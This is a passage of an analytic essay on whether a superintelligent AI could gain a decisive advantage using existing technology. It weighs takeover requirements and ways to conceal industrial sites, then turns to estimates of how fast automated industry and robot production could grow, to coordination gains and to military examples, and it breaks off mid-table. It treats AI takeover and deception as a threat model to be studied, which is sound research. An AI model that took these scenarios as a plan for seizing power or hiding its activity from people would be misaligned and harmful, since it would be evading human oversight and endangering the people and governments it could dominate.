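Three of these requirements resemble limits in the table, and the researchers arrived at them without relying on nanotechnology. But extinction is much harder to achieve than control, and people who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) makes this objection by citing Rotterdam, where German bombers killed about 1,150 people in 1940. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after losing roughly 0.01 percent of its population in the bombing.

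The example supports the general point better than the number. German troops were already deep inside the Netherlands, and the Dutch had little hope of holding out. Over the following months, bombing killed tens of thousands of people in Britain, but Britain did not surrender. An AI planning to frighten a country into submission would have to know whether its situation was more like that of the Netherlands or Britain.

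Still, the objection removes Vermeer's last requirement, since a ruler can let people keep the power stations running. It leaves the need to control physical systems and the need for help. Human help can be enough to take control of a state. Stalin rose to control the Soviet Union through a party office and a series of alliances, with no technology that his rivals lacked. But it took him years, and other people had already built the state.

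Concealment is harder to judge. A large industrial site uses a lot of power, gives off heat and receives shipments, and satellites can see much of this. Superintelligence would help more with disguising the site's purpose than with hiding the site. A factory that makes delivery drones looks the same whoever ends up using them, and a government doesn't need to hide its factories if others regard industrial growth as normal. Even rivals who understand a threat may not act on it. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it, although Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981 before it started up.

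The limits also interact. Hiring more workers speeds up construction but increases the number of people who might talk. Splitting the work among small sites makes it harder to notice but slower to finish. Growing faster shortens the dangerous period but makes the danger more obvious. An AI with a good answer to each of the four limits might not have one plan that works for all of them at once.

### Refuting an argument and refuting its conclusion

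Suppose someone argues that a traveller will miss a flight because the car has broken down and there is no other way to reach the airport. Pointing out that there is a train refutes the argument, but the traveller will still miss the flight if the train drivers are on strike.

The existing-technology reply likewise challenges the modelable-regime argument, whose first premise is that decisive power needs machines or processes that nobody has built. If known machines could be decisive, that premise is false and the argument fails, no matter how slow construction is or how unpredictable the enemy is. Its conclusion, that intelligence alone gives no quick decisive strategic advantage, might still be true for other reasons. Sceptics who want to keep that conclusion need a new argument, which would go roughly as follows.

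1. A quick decisive advantage would have to come from new designs or from known machines.
2. New designs strong enough to be decisive need slow experiments.
3. Every plan that uses known machines runs into at least one of the four limits, and intelligence cannot remove that limit quickly.
4. So there is no quick decisive advantage.

The second step combines two premises of the original argument, so sceptics must still defend their claims about chemistry and testing, and now the third step as well. The third step is very general. It covers every plan, including plans by governments that already own factories and armies, although a different limit may defeat each one. Defenders of the reply need only one plan, but that plan must get past all four limits. They cannot take the factories from a scenario in which a state supplies them and the secrecy from another in which a hidden AI avoids detection.

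Whether the reply sidesteps the original argument and whether it only shifts the difficulty are therefore separate questions. The first depends on whether known machines could ever be decisive, and the second on whether they could be decisive soon. Someone can consistently hold that the reply defeats the original argument without making a rapid takeover any more likely.

The four limits affect these questions differently. Construction time causes delay, but an overwhelming robot army that took thirty years to build would still refute the first premise, though it wouldn't support a prediction of sudden takeover. Opponents might prevent domination altogether. If a country with nuclear weapons could always inflict too much damage for conquest to be worthwhile, however many drones it faced, then no quantity of known machines would give complete world domination. Decisive power would require a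 new invention, and the first premise would be true.

The unpredictability of opponents is also the difficulty most similar to the original doubt about untested nanomachines. An engineer cannot trust an untested nanomachine because small errors in the calculation lead to large errors in the result, and a general cannot trust an untested war plan for much the same reason. A war plan is harder to test than a nanomachine because the enemy learns from the trial. Construction time is a more ordinary problem, and firms already estimate it with some success.

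### Known industry first, new inventions later

A third view treats known machines and new inventions as stages of one process. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and William MacAskill of the research institute Forethought describe an industrial explosion in three phases. AI first directs human labour, then robots and factories reproduce without people, and finally manufacturing becomes atomically precise, which is close to Drexler's nanotechnology. On this view, ordinary industry first gives the AI money, robots and thousands of laboratories, so it can run experiments and does not have to design a molecular machine correctly without them.

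On this view, the sceptics are right that experiments remain necessary and that the most powerful technologies come late. The sceptical essay on nanobots grants in turn that automated factories and capable robots would shorten the wait. The remaining disagreement is about how much they would shorten it.

Amodei's account of biology gives some reason to expect a large gain. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half the field's progress. He thinks many more talented researchers could raise that rate tenfold or more, partly because most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. He cites the gene-editing technique CRISPR, which came about 25 years after biologists first learned of the bacterial immune system behind it.

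More laboratories help much less when each experiment depends on the last. If a programme needs 50 rounds and each round takes two weeks, it will last nearly two years whether there are ten laboratories or ten thousand. Extra laboratories can try more variations in each round, which may reduce the number of rounds, and robots can work through the night, but neither makes a slow chemical reaction finish sooner. Nobody knows yet whether developing molecular machinery is more like making a collection of separate discoveries or a long chain of dependent ones.

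The order of the phases also affects who is at risk and when. If a leader had already outgrown everyone else in the second phase, it could dominate them without the third. Otherwise, it would be running its most important experiments in full view of rivals with their own factories and laboratories.

Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates of computing needs Karnofsky used, thinks a large population of superhuman AIs would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light within a year or two. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AIs would improve very quickly once they automated AI research. But it treats as an open question whether a shortage of highly skilled workers is the main thing holding back such technologies now.

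Epoch AI proposes that researchers choose one technology, specify the number, speed and tools of the AIs working on it, and estimate how long the work would take. It knows of only one public attempt at such an estimate, an analysis of solar power by Damon Binder. For molecular manufacturing, the three phases give an order of events but no dates.

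## How fast existing industry could copy itself

Growth is easier to estimate for ordinary industry than for molecular machinery, because governments record what each industry buys, what equipment it owns and how quickly that equipment wears out. If robots and AIs did all the work, those records would be almost enough to calculate how fast factories could build more factories. The existing-technology reply depends on this growth rate, because an industrial base that doubles every ten years gives rivals decades to respond, while one that doubles every ten months grows a thousandfold in a little over eight years.

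### The von Neumann growth rate

Suppose a stock of machines produces new machines worth 0.9 of its value each year, while 0.1 wears out. If the owner puts every new machine to work making more machines, the stock grows at a net rate of 0.8 a year. Growth compounds continuously, so after t years the stock is exp(0.8t) times its starting size. It doubles every (ln 2)/0.8 years, or about ten months.

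If the owner reinvests half of the output, this adds 0.45 to the stock, and wear still removes 0.1. Growth falls to 0.35 a year, and the stock takes about two years to double. Halving reinvestment more than halves growth because the owner has to replace worn-out machines before adding any.

When an industry makes more than one kind of product, its growth also depends on how it divides its machines among them. Suppose a workshop needs 0.75 machines and half a tonne of steel for each machine it builds per year, and a steel mill needs one machine for each tonne of steel it makes per year. Building one machine a year then requires 0.75 machines in the workshop and 0.5 in the mill, or 1.25 in total. Ignoring wear, the stock of machines can grow at a rate of at most 1/1.25, or 0.8, per year. It reaches that rate only with 60 percent of the machines in the workshop and 40 percent in the mill. Steel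 piles up if the mill has more than 40 percent, and the workshop runs short of steel if the mill has less.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate for any number of industries. Write x for the list of every industry's output, Ax for the materials and parts that the industries use up, Dx for the equipment that replaces what has worn out, and Bx for the whole stock of equipment they need. If nobody consumes anything and every industry grows at the same rate g, then

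x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The von Neumann growth rate is the largest g for which some mix of industries satisfies this equation. It doesn't depend on the economy's size, so a small automated economy could grow as fast as a large one if it contained every industry it needed.

The equation has no term for workers, so it cannot usefully describe a present-day economy. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* describes labour as probably the only key input that people cannot readily scale up as the economy grows. The equation becomes relevant once machines can do workers' jobs, because factories can then increase the supply of labour by building more machines.

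### An automated economy using today's methods

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), calculated this rate for the United States in the post series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). His main source is the country's input-output table, the official statistics on what each industry buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s. According to Binder's shorter essay *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Leontief used them in 1945 to project how much steel the country would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points.

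Binder used the 2017 table, which covers about 400 industries, and figures on how much equipment each industry has, how fast it wears out and how many hours it runs. He assumed that AIs and robots can do every job but that production does not improve in any other way. If their labour cost nothing, American industry could grow at a rate of 0.61 a year with plants running as they do now. If plants were staffed around the clock and stopped only for normal maintenance, the rate would be 0.85.

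The cost of robots and computers slows growth only slightly. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000. Working nearly nonstop at $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Including robots and data centres lowers the growth rate from 0.85 to 0.79 per year. If both cost ten times as much, the rate falls to 0.46, and the economy still doubles in 18 months.

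The assumed price is well below the roughly $100,000 that humanoid robots cost today. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd suggests that costs might fall by about 20 percent each time production doubles, as they did for solar energy. At that rate, the price would reach $30,000 once production had grown about fortyfold, a modest increase for an industrial explosion.

Construction delays matter more. If every new machine in the first example sat idle for six months, the machines entering service at any time would have been built by the smaller stock that existed half a year earlier. The growth rate would then satisfy g = 0.9 exp(−g/2) − 0.1, which gives about 0.58 instead of 0.8. The same delay reduces growth more in a faster-growing economy. In Binder's model, an average wait of one year for buildings and three months for equipment lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.57. Most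 factories take one to two years to build, but materials arrive gradually, so on average they wait about half the construction time.

He also allows for mines and oil wells getting worse. Over the first several doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines might need two to three times as much equipment per tonne, but all the metals together would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year because mining is a small part of the economy. Oil is a bigger problem, since building an economy four times as large would use most of the remaining oil reserves. Switching entirely to solar panels with four hours of batteries, at the costs projected for 2030, would lower the growth rate to 0.45 a year, and nuclear power would give 0.50. The solar figure is on the high side, since four hours of storage would not get a grid through the night.

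Each row below adds one more cost to those above it.

| Costs included | Growth per year and doubling time, with normal downtime | The same, with no downtime at all |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Construction delays | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
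| Consumption, under a standard model of saving | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

Binder expects a real automated economy to fall between the two columns. Unlike the other rows, the last one depends on a choice about how much to consume, and a government preparing for war could hold consumption down. He gives the example of two countries that start out equal and could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests only half, the first will have about twice the output of the second after two years.

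The results do not seem specific to the United States, since a rougher calculation for other rich countries gave similar rates. The assumption of full automation is much less secure. The lathes and steel mills in Binder's calculation are already in production, but full automation also requires robots that can do any manual job, and no such robot is on sale.

### The slow first doubling

The mix of industries in the United States is far from the one that would grow fastest. Machinery makes up 1.1 percent of the country's output, but would make up 17 percent in the economy that Binder describes. Construction would have to rise from under 5 percent to nearly 20 percent. Much of the country's equipment serves shops, hospitals and homes, and can't make steel.

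In the second part of his series, Binder modelled the change from one mix to the other, starting from the moment when machines can do all the work. He held consumption at its present level and looked for the investment plan that led to the fastest growth. He used the output of utilities, which is mostly energy, as the best single measure of progress because every industry needs energy and power stations take a lot of capital to build. With plants running around the clock and no construction delays, that output doubles in 2.4 years. The second doubling takes 1.4 years and the third 1.1. With realistic delays, the first doubling takes about four years and the second about two.

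The result depends little on how much people save. Even if they saved only 30 percent of national income and construction took a year, energy output would double within seven years. Stripping existing buildings and machines for reuse would shorten this by a few months at most, because people are still using most of them and much of the rest is housing.

Binder also worked out a simpler case in which investors build a separate automated economy and keep investing part of the nation's output in it. If they invested 13 percent, about what the country now invests in physical capital, total output would double in about five years. With only 0.1 percent, it would take about twelve. Investing 130 times less adds only about seven years because the new economy's own growth soon matters more than the outside contributions. At a growth rate of 0.6 a year, starting with a tenth as much delays growth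 by ln 10/0.6 years, or a little under four.

These figures partly support the existing-technology reply, because an actor with a small foothold would be years rather than generations behind one with a large economy. But the smaller actor would need to survive those years and rely on outside suppliers for everything it could not yet make. The figures also count against Turchin's one-year schedule. Even a country that started with a quarter of world output, and so needed only two doublings, would take nearly four years with no construction delays and about six with realistic ones.

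### Older methods and disposable machines

Today's factories suit human workers at human wages, so estimates that assume their methods stay fixed are probably too low for how fast robots could expand them. In the third part of the series, Binder asked what would happen if the owners of an automated economy chose production methods suited to automation, without using new inventions.

The safest change for factories without people is to stop building things that only people need, such as offices, payroll departments and locker rooms. With construction delays included, this raises the rate to about 0.88 a year.

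Going back to old methods gives a more surprising gain. Over the past seventy years, American manufacturers have saved labour by adding machinery. This raised output per worker but also the capital needed for each unit of output, which lowers the von Neumann growth rate. The rate calculated from historical tables has fallen by more than half since 1947. A steel mill from that year with fifty workers and simple equipment could suit a robot economy better than a modern one with five workers and much more machinery. Binder took the goods he could compare across five separate years between 1947 and 2017 and let a computer choose the cheapest method for each. The rate comes to 1.12 a year when the calculation counts only goods measured in physical units, such as tonnes, and leaves out what people need.

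Binder's central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. The upper part of that range depends on cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts thirty years is a poor investment when the economy will be twice as large next year, because for most of its working life it will be a tiny part of the total. Someone would still have to design the cheaper equipment, and Binder's limits on how far engineers could go in this direction with each kind are estimates by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements.

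The 1947 mill is a good example of rearranged technology. It worked with fifty men, but nobody has run one with robots. Equipment redesigned to last one year instead of thirty is closer to a new design, even if its materials are ordinary. The fastest estimates therefore lack some of the certainty that comes from relying on existing technology.

### Robots that pay for themselves

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) reached a similar figure with much simpler methods. They first noted that American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, the capital would take about two years to produce its own value. They thought factories run by very capable AIs might be two to four times as productive, and estimated a doubling time of about a year or less.

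The comparison is crude. Much of what factories make, such as food and medicine, cannot become part of a new factory, which would slow the copying. On the other hand, capital can double in less than the two years it takes to earn back its cost, because new capital starts producing before then. With continuous reinvestment, it would double in about 17 months.

For their second estimate, Davidson and Hadshar imagined that capable humanoid robots suddenly became available. A robot that worked day and night, and was twice as productive as an average labourer on $40,000 a year, would produce about $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price is based on factory owners recovering their costs over about ten years. For the number of robots to double every few months, owners would have to build new factories just as quickly and recover their costs much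 sooner. Accounting for this raised the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human staff then lowered it to about one year.

The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting the first method. Their estimates of the initial doubling time also vary a little. The main text gives around a year, while the appendix ends with "a few years", partly because high-demand products, such as solar panels and electric cars, have doubled about every two years.

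*The Industrial Explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar, assumes that all output is reinvested, as one of them acknowledged in the online discussion. People now consume about 80 percent of output, and if that continued, each doubling of industry would take five times as long. Davidson and Hadshar also think that robots would become easier to make with experience, and that the growth rate would itself double after the robot population had doubled one to five times. Another participant thought this estimate was too slow, because a superintelligence would learn more from each robot it built, so costs would fall faster than they have for human manufacturers.

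### The first years of robot production

Most of these estimates assume that capable robots are already in place or arrive with the rest of the economy. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) asked how many robots the world could make in the years after they became useful. They assumed that people would manage and staff the factories, mostly left out robots helping to build more robots, and did not try to model what would change if a superintelligence were in charge.

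Their starting point is what factories made in 2025. For the forecasts, they supposed that demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Possible yearly rate at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million as a central estimate |
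| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | No separate forecast |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | 150–600 million, from historical comparisons only |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

The six-month doubling time for humanoids is probably not a reliable trend. Few humanoids can do useful work yet, so most buyers want them for research or publicity. It is also easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners.

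Denain and Rivière looked at earlier emergencies to see how much sudden demand can speed up production. American fighter production was growing by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War raised demand, and by a factor of 2.8 a year once it had. For American tanks the factor rose from 2.57 to 4.47, and for Soviet tanks from 1.32 to 1.91. American synthetic rubber production went from almost no growth to a factor of 4.65 a year, but even with enormous government spending, the industry took four years to build from nearly nothing.

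In the cases considered most comparable, a shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Applying the same increase to arms, drones and wheeled robots suggests they would double every 10 to 16 months. The Ukraine war had a smaller effect on drone production. The yearly growth factor for world production of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, rose from 1.11 to 1.32. Makers that started in small workshops still reached more than 2 million drones a year, so drone production can grow quickly without large factories.

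The wartime figures may not apply well to robots. American carmakers could convert existing plants to make aircraft, but a reader commenting on Todd's estimates suggests that turning a car factory into a modern robot factory is a bigger change. Denain and Rivière are more optimistic about assembly, since putting together a humanoid is mechanically similar to putting together a car. They think a new factory could be ready in six to nine months in China if money were no object, although ten to twelve months is more usual. Building one takes two years or more in most Western countries, but converting a car plant might take only six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas factories.

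Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, so building a million robots would hardly affect demand for them. The scarce parts would be precision gears, or reducers, which convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A typical humanoid in Denain and Rivière's analysis needs six planetary reducers. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for only 500,000 humanoids even if they had no other use. Production of another kind of reducer sets the same limit, and more dexterous hands could triple the number of gears per robot. But reducers, unlike chips, don't need to be made in clean rooms, and Denain and Rivière think a rush of demand could increase supply ten to thirty times.

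That would allow 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. They think even a billion drones a year would be hard to reach by the end of 2030. The billions of armed drones Amodei warns about would therefore require either more time, or a faster way of building them than human manufacturers seem likely to find.

### Growth from a small base

The robot industry in Denain and Rivière's cautious forecast grows faster than the whole economy in Binder's. Binder expects an economy to double about every year. Denain and Rivière expect a few million robots after three years of urgent effort. Going from 16,000 humanoids in 2025 to 10 million in 2030 means doubling more than nine times in five years, or about once every six and a half months.

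The robot industry can grow faster than the von Neumann growth rate while it is small. A robot maker that doubles its orders for steel or cameras hardly affects the industries that supply them, so it can expand until some supplier can't keep up, as would soon happen with reducers. Once robots and their factories make up a large part of the economy, every supplier has to expand too, including the mines and power stations, and the von Neumann growth rate then limits growth.

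The two forecasts are roughly compatible for the years they both cover. Binder's transition model projects about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight, with plants running around the clock. Denain and Rivière forecast production of several million robots a year by the end of the third year of their forecast, and think robots helping to build robots would shorten the timetable after the first few waves.

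Ten million humanoids working day and night could do the jobs of about 40 million people, under 1 percent of the world's working-age population. If the number of robots doubled every year, it would reach 100 million in a little over three years, and those robots could do the work of more people than live in the United States. So a leader that began with capable robots at the end of 2027 might have an overwhelming workforce in the mid-2030s, even if superintelligence contributed nothing beyond operating the robots. That would be fast by historical standards, but hard to call sudden.

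A superintelligent AI managing industry could shorten both the early years and the later doublings, but not the slow physical steps. One participant in the discussion of Todd's estimates thought a further fivefold speed-up was plausible, but gave no calculation.

### Chips, repairs and energy

Several readers of Binder's first post doubted that chip production could keep up, because advanced chips need unusually complicated factories with long lead times and AI companies already struggle to buy enough chips. Binder, writing as djbinder, replied that growth from today's equipment is different from growth in an economy that has already adjusted. He argued that chip plants would be a small part of the adjusted economy's capital, and that if they took longer to build, the economy could build more of them in advance. He said he had not studied the question in detail.

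This answer is good for the long run but weaker for the first few years. Binder modelled the transition with only 71 broad industries, so the newest chip plants are grouped with makers of much simpler electronics. A shortage of one specialised machine could delay everything that needs advanced chips without affecting the category's average. He also assumes that an AI needs about as much computing power as a human brain. He accepts that chips could slow growth considerably if it needed a thousand times more, although he expects falling computing costs to solve that problem fairly soon.

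The journalist Timothy B. Lee raises a broader version of this worry in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra. He says that much of what keeps a chip plant running is unwritten knowledge, such as which setting prevents a fault on one particular machine. If everyone in the industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks, he thinks other people might take decades to restart production. An input-output table records how much electricity and silicon a chip plant buys but doesn't measure its technicians' knowledge.

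Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AIs on this knowledge, and that more capable AIs could learn the rest by trial and error. She thinks AI will more likely than not be able to maintain and expand its own industrial base without people within ten years. Lee gives that less than a 10 percent chance within twenty. Cotra's reply is strongest if automation is gradual, so that AIs can learn from experts while they are still there. Trial and error also requires experiments. Learning to run an unfamiliar plant this way is usually less uncertain than inventing a molecular machine, but it still takes time and wastes material.

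Lee also thinks reliability is harder to achieve than a good demonstration. Six years before the conversation, he visited a company with working pavement delivery robots and expected to see them everywhere soon. They are still uncommon, perhaps because repairs cost too much for a business with small margins. He expects a gap of ten to twenty years between the first humanoid with a full range of human abilities and 100 million or more affordable ones. Denain and Rivière estimate a much faster increase, but they assume a sudden leap in robotic ability and nearly unlimited demand. Lee expects the need for better durability to hold both back.

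The main objection about energy is that a power source takes time to repay the energy used to make it. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, so its energy payback time is ten days. An economy that relies on these panels cannot double much faster than that, however little it takes to make everything else. Real panels take far longer. A participant in the discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's paper cites a range of one to four years and concludes that a solar-powered factory would take years to copy itself, especially if it needs enough storage for machines that cannot stop at night.

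Binder's figures for solar power already account for making the panels, and they give a doubling time of about a year and a half. The objection is therefore a reason to prefer the slower end of his estimates for a solar economy with today's panels. Faster doubling would need lighter panels that nobody mass-produces. An actor that cared more about winning than about the climate could also burn coal, which is plentiful enough to support many doublings. Environmental harm is a strong reason for a society not to grow this way, but it does not physically prevent a ruthless government or AI from doing so.

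*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to increase output thirtyfold. That may well be true of oil. But a thirtyfold increase is nearly five doublings, and a country whose industry doubled only three times while its rivals stood still would have eight times the industry it started with.

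### Economists' low forecasts

Many economists expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth. Binder criticises one Nobel laureate's forecast that the effect will be about 1 percent of American GDP over a decade. Binder thinks such forecasters largely assume their conclusion, because they treat AI as a tool with roughly its present abilities. He argues that growth would be ten times faster than economists predict if machines could do every job, so economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen.

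He replies that the usual economic objections are not about physical production. His calculation assumes no new ideas, so it does not depend on whether they are getting harder to find. Even if childcare and live music become expensive compared with manufactured goods, steel mills can run without them. These are fair replies about how many factories or drones a country can build. They would be less convincing in an argument about living standards, where the price of childcare matters a great deal.

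The weak-link objection is more serious, because it applies to production itself. Binder replies that workers freed from other jobs could do whatever machines cannot. If people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before the economy ran out of workers, and he expects the remaining tasks to be automated by then. Lee's examples suggest that workers could not move between jobs so easily. The last 1 percent of the work at a mine in Chile needs a person at that mine, and a former accountant in Ohio may not be able or willing to go there. Still, Binder's reply shows that needing people for a small share of the work would not necessarily prevent several doublings, particularly if a government could decide where people worked.

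Binder also dismisses the time companies will take to adopt AI. He calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" because nobody knows whether AI able to do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable in a forecast of when rapid growth will begin, but a few extra years could give rivals who can already see the robots being built enough time to build their own.

Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, remarked that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right. The input-output tables make it hard to argue that factories are inherently too slow to copy themselves, but they don't show when robots will be able to run the factories.

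## What better coordination gains from the same equipment

Copying factories takes years, even by the fastest of these estimates. Better management could begin as soon as an AI took charge, because the workers and machines already exist. The gain would matter most while the AI still had few robots.

### Directing human workers

Davidson and Hadshar call this first phase of an industrial explosion AI-directed human labour. They imagine manual workers carrying phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI watch the work and advise each person. The AI could also use the recordings to improve how a whole factory runs, or to coordinate the people on a large project. They estimate, with little confidence, that this phase could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three gains: workers about twice as productive, firms about three times as productive, and about twice as many manual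 workers. The product is 12, which they round down.

The figure for workers comes from studies of how much output varies among people doing the same job. In one study of mostly manual jobs, the standard deviation was about 20 percent of average output. If output follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above average, a level about one in 700 reach, produces 1.6 times the average. A similar study gives 1.9 times. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that an AI could bring most people close to that level.

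One critic objected that the estimate depends on assuming that workers' output follows a bell curve. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, copying what they do would far more than double output. Defenders of the estimate replied that measured output in ordinary jobs looks roughly like a bell curve, and that extreme differences appear mainly in elite knowledge work. The critic answered that most of these measurements come from work in which nobody could stand out very far, such as packing boxes on a conveyor, where no one can work faster than the conveyor moves.

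The shape of the curve matters less than the size of the spread. A skewed distribution with the same 20 percent standard deviation would put the one-in-700 worker at about 1.8 times the average instead of 1.6. A wider spread would change the result much more. Davidson and Hadshar cite a study, based on the dollar value of performance, in which workers one, two and three standard deviations up produced 2, 7 and 25 times as much as the median worker. If the objection is right, then, the estimate is too low. But the objection also assumes that an AI can pass on whatever makes the best workers good. An AI could tell a welder which joint to do first, but it couldn't pass on physical skills such as a steady hand.

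The threefold gain for firms comes from three papers on how productivity varies between firms, in which a firm two standard deviations above average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. Davidson and Hadshar chose two standard deviations rather than three because good planning doesn't give a firm better machines. However, the best firms probably also employ better workers, so multiplying the two gains counts part of that advantage twice.

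Doubling the number of manual workers would depend on office workers changing jobs once AI had taken over theirs, not on better coordination. A reader of the estimate pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so there may not be enough office workers to double the manual workforce. Many might also prefer to live on benefits, and those who did switch would need tools and somewhere to work.

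That leaves a gain of about sixfold from better coordination, equal to roughly two and a half doublings of industry. Even this looks high where machines do most of the work, and it is more than Davidson and Hadshar assume for automated factories. Binder's growth rates with and without downtime suggest that running the equipment for longer hours could perhaps double its output. The rest would have to come from running it faster, wasting less or making more useful things. A steel furnace leaves little room for such gains, but a building site leaves more because people there can spend much of the day waiting for materials or for another crew to finish.

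### What flawless logistics would mean

People who expect a superintelligence to run logistics with almost no waste usually mean less idle stock, fewer delays and faster repair. All of these can be valuable, but the equipment limits how much each can improve.

If a truck runs for ten days, breaks down, waits six days for a spare part and spends four days in the workshop, it is running half the time. An army with 100 such trucks would have 50 running on average. If an AI always had the right part ready, the cycle would shrink from twenty days to fourteen and about 71 trucks would be running. Halving the workshop time as well would raise the number to 83. The army would gain 33 working trucks without building any, but even perfect maintenance could never give it more than 100.

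Faster delivery also frees stock. If the army uses 100 tonnes of supplies a day and deliveries take thirty days, 3,000 tonnes are in transit at any time. Cutting the delivery time to ten days reduces that to 1,000 tonnes and gives the army a one-time gain of 2,000 tonnes.

Removing delays from a supply line helps much less when they are not at its slowest stage. Suppose a port can unload 1,000 tonnes a day, a railway can carry 600 tonnes inland, and trucks can take 400 tonnes from the railhead to the front. If an AI removed every delay at the port and doubled its capacity, the front would still get only 400 tonnes a day, and the extra cargo would pile up on the dock.

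A good manager would start with the trucks. If they spend half their time queueing, removing the queues raises their capacity to 800 tonnes. Deliveries rise only to 600 tonnes, a 50 percent gain with the same vehicles, because the railway becomes the bottleneck. Raising deliveries further requires finding unused railway capacity or expanding the railway.

A peacetime retailer can keep stocks low if it knows roughly what customers will buy, but an army keeps extra fuel and ammunition partly because an enemy may destroy a bridge or a depot. An AI could safely trim those stocks only as far as it could predict such attacks. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* argues that better resupply could not have made up for Russia's failure to plan for determined resistance when it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

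### France in 1940

Military history has examples of larger gains from coordination than factory management does. In May 1940 Germany attacked France and the Low Countries with about 3 million men and 2,400 tanks. The French, British, Belgian and Dutch forces had about as many men, more tanks and far more guns, though Germany had more aircraft in the battle. France asked for an armistice within six weeks.

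One explanation is that the Germans used similar equipment better. They grouped their tanks with infantry, artillery and engineers in the same divisions, and most of the tanks had radios. The French spread many of their tanks among infantry units and relied heavily on telephones and messengers, so their orders often arrived after the situation had changed.

Some historians instead emphasise a mistake by the Allies. The French high command sent its best mobile troops north into Belgium and the Netherlands, leaving weaker divisions near Sedan, where the main German attack came through the Ardennes forest. Others give more credit to German air power, which badly shook the defenders at Sedan.

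These explanations are compatible, but while an AI could reasonably hope to repeat the gain from faster orders, it could not count on its enemy sending the reserves to the wrong place. The German plan was also a gamble, because the columns sat for several days in long traffic jams on the Ardennes roads, where a determined air attack could have wrecked them.

Coordination helped defenders in the same war. *From Data to Victory* (2026), an article in a US military journal, says that British air defence benefited greatly from radar, but that the methods for handling information and giving orders were just as important. A radar warning is of little use if it reaches fighter pilots too late.

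### The Gulf War and the price of mistakes

In 1991, a US-led coalition of 795,000 troops destroyed an Iraqi army of several hundred thousand in and around Kuwait in under six weeks and lost only 240 people. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle compared the usual explanations for this result with the record of the ground fighting.

He found that air power could not explain the result by itself. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and at least 600 of them belonged to units that fought back. The whole German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944. Superior numbers don't explain the result either, because the Iraqis were not badly outnumbered in several of the main battles. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade attacked an Iraqi brigade of about the same size head-on and destroyed it without any American casualties.

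Better tanks don't seem to be the explanation either, since US Marines with 1960s tanks lost fewer of them than the Army did with its new ones. The Army's own exercises in the Mojave Desert are stronger evidence. Visiting units with the newest American tank, the M1A1, fought a highly skilled practice enemy equipped with simulated Soviet T-72s, the type Iraq's best units used. The practice enemy almost always won.

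Biddle also argued that Iraqi incompetence alone could not explain such a one-sided defeat, because earlier armies had fought about as badly without losing so heavily. He concluded that skill and technology multiply each other's effects, because advanced weapons let a skilled attacker exploit mistakes that would once have done the defender much less harm.

His main example is the battle of 73 Easting. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles showed the Americans where to aim and did not stop their shells. Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force, so many crews were probably not in their tanks when the attack began. The Americans had heat-detecting sights that let them see through a sandstorm that blinded the Iraqi gunners.

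Researchers had reconstructed this battle almost minute by minute in a computer simulation, so Biddle could change one thing at a time and see what happened to the 68 or so American vehicles.

| Version of the battle | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
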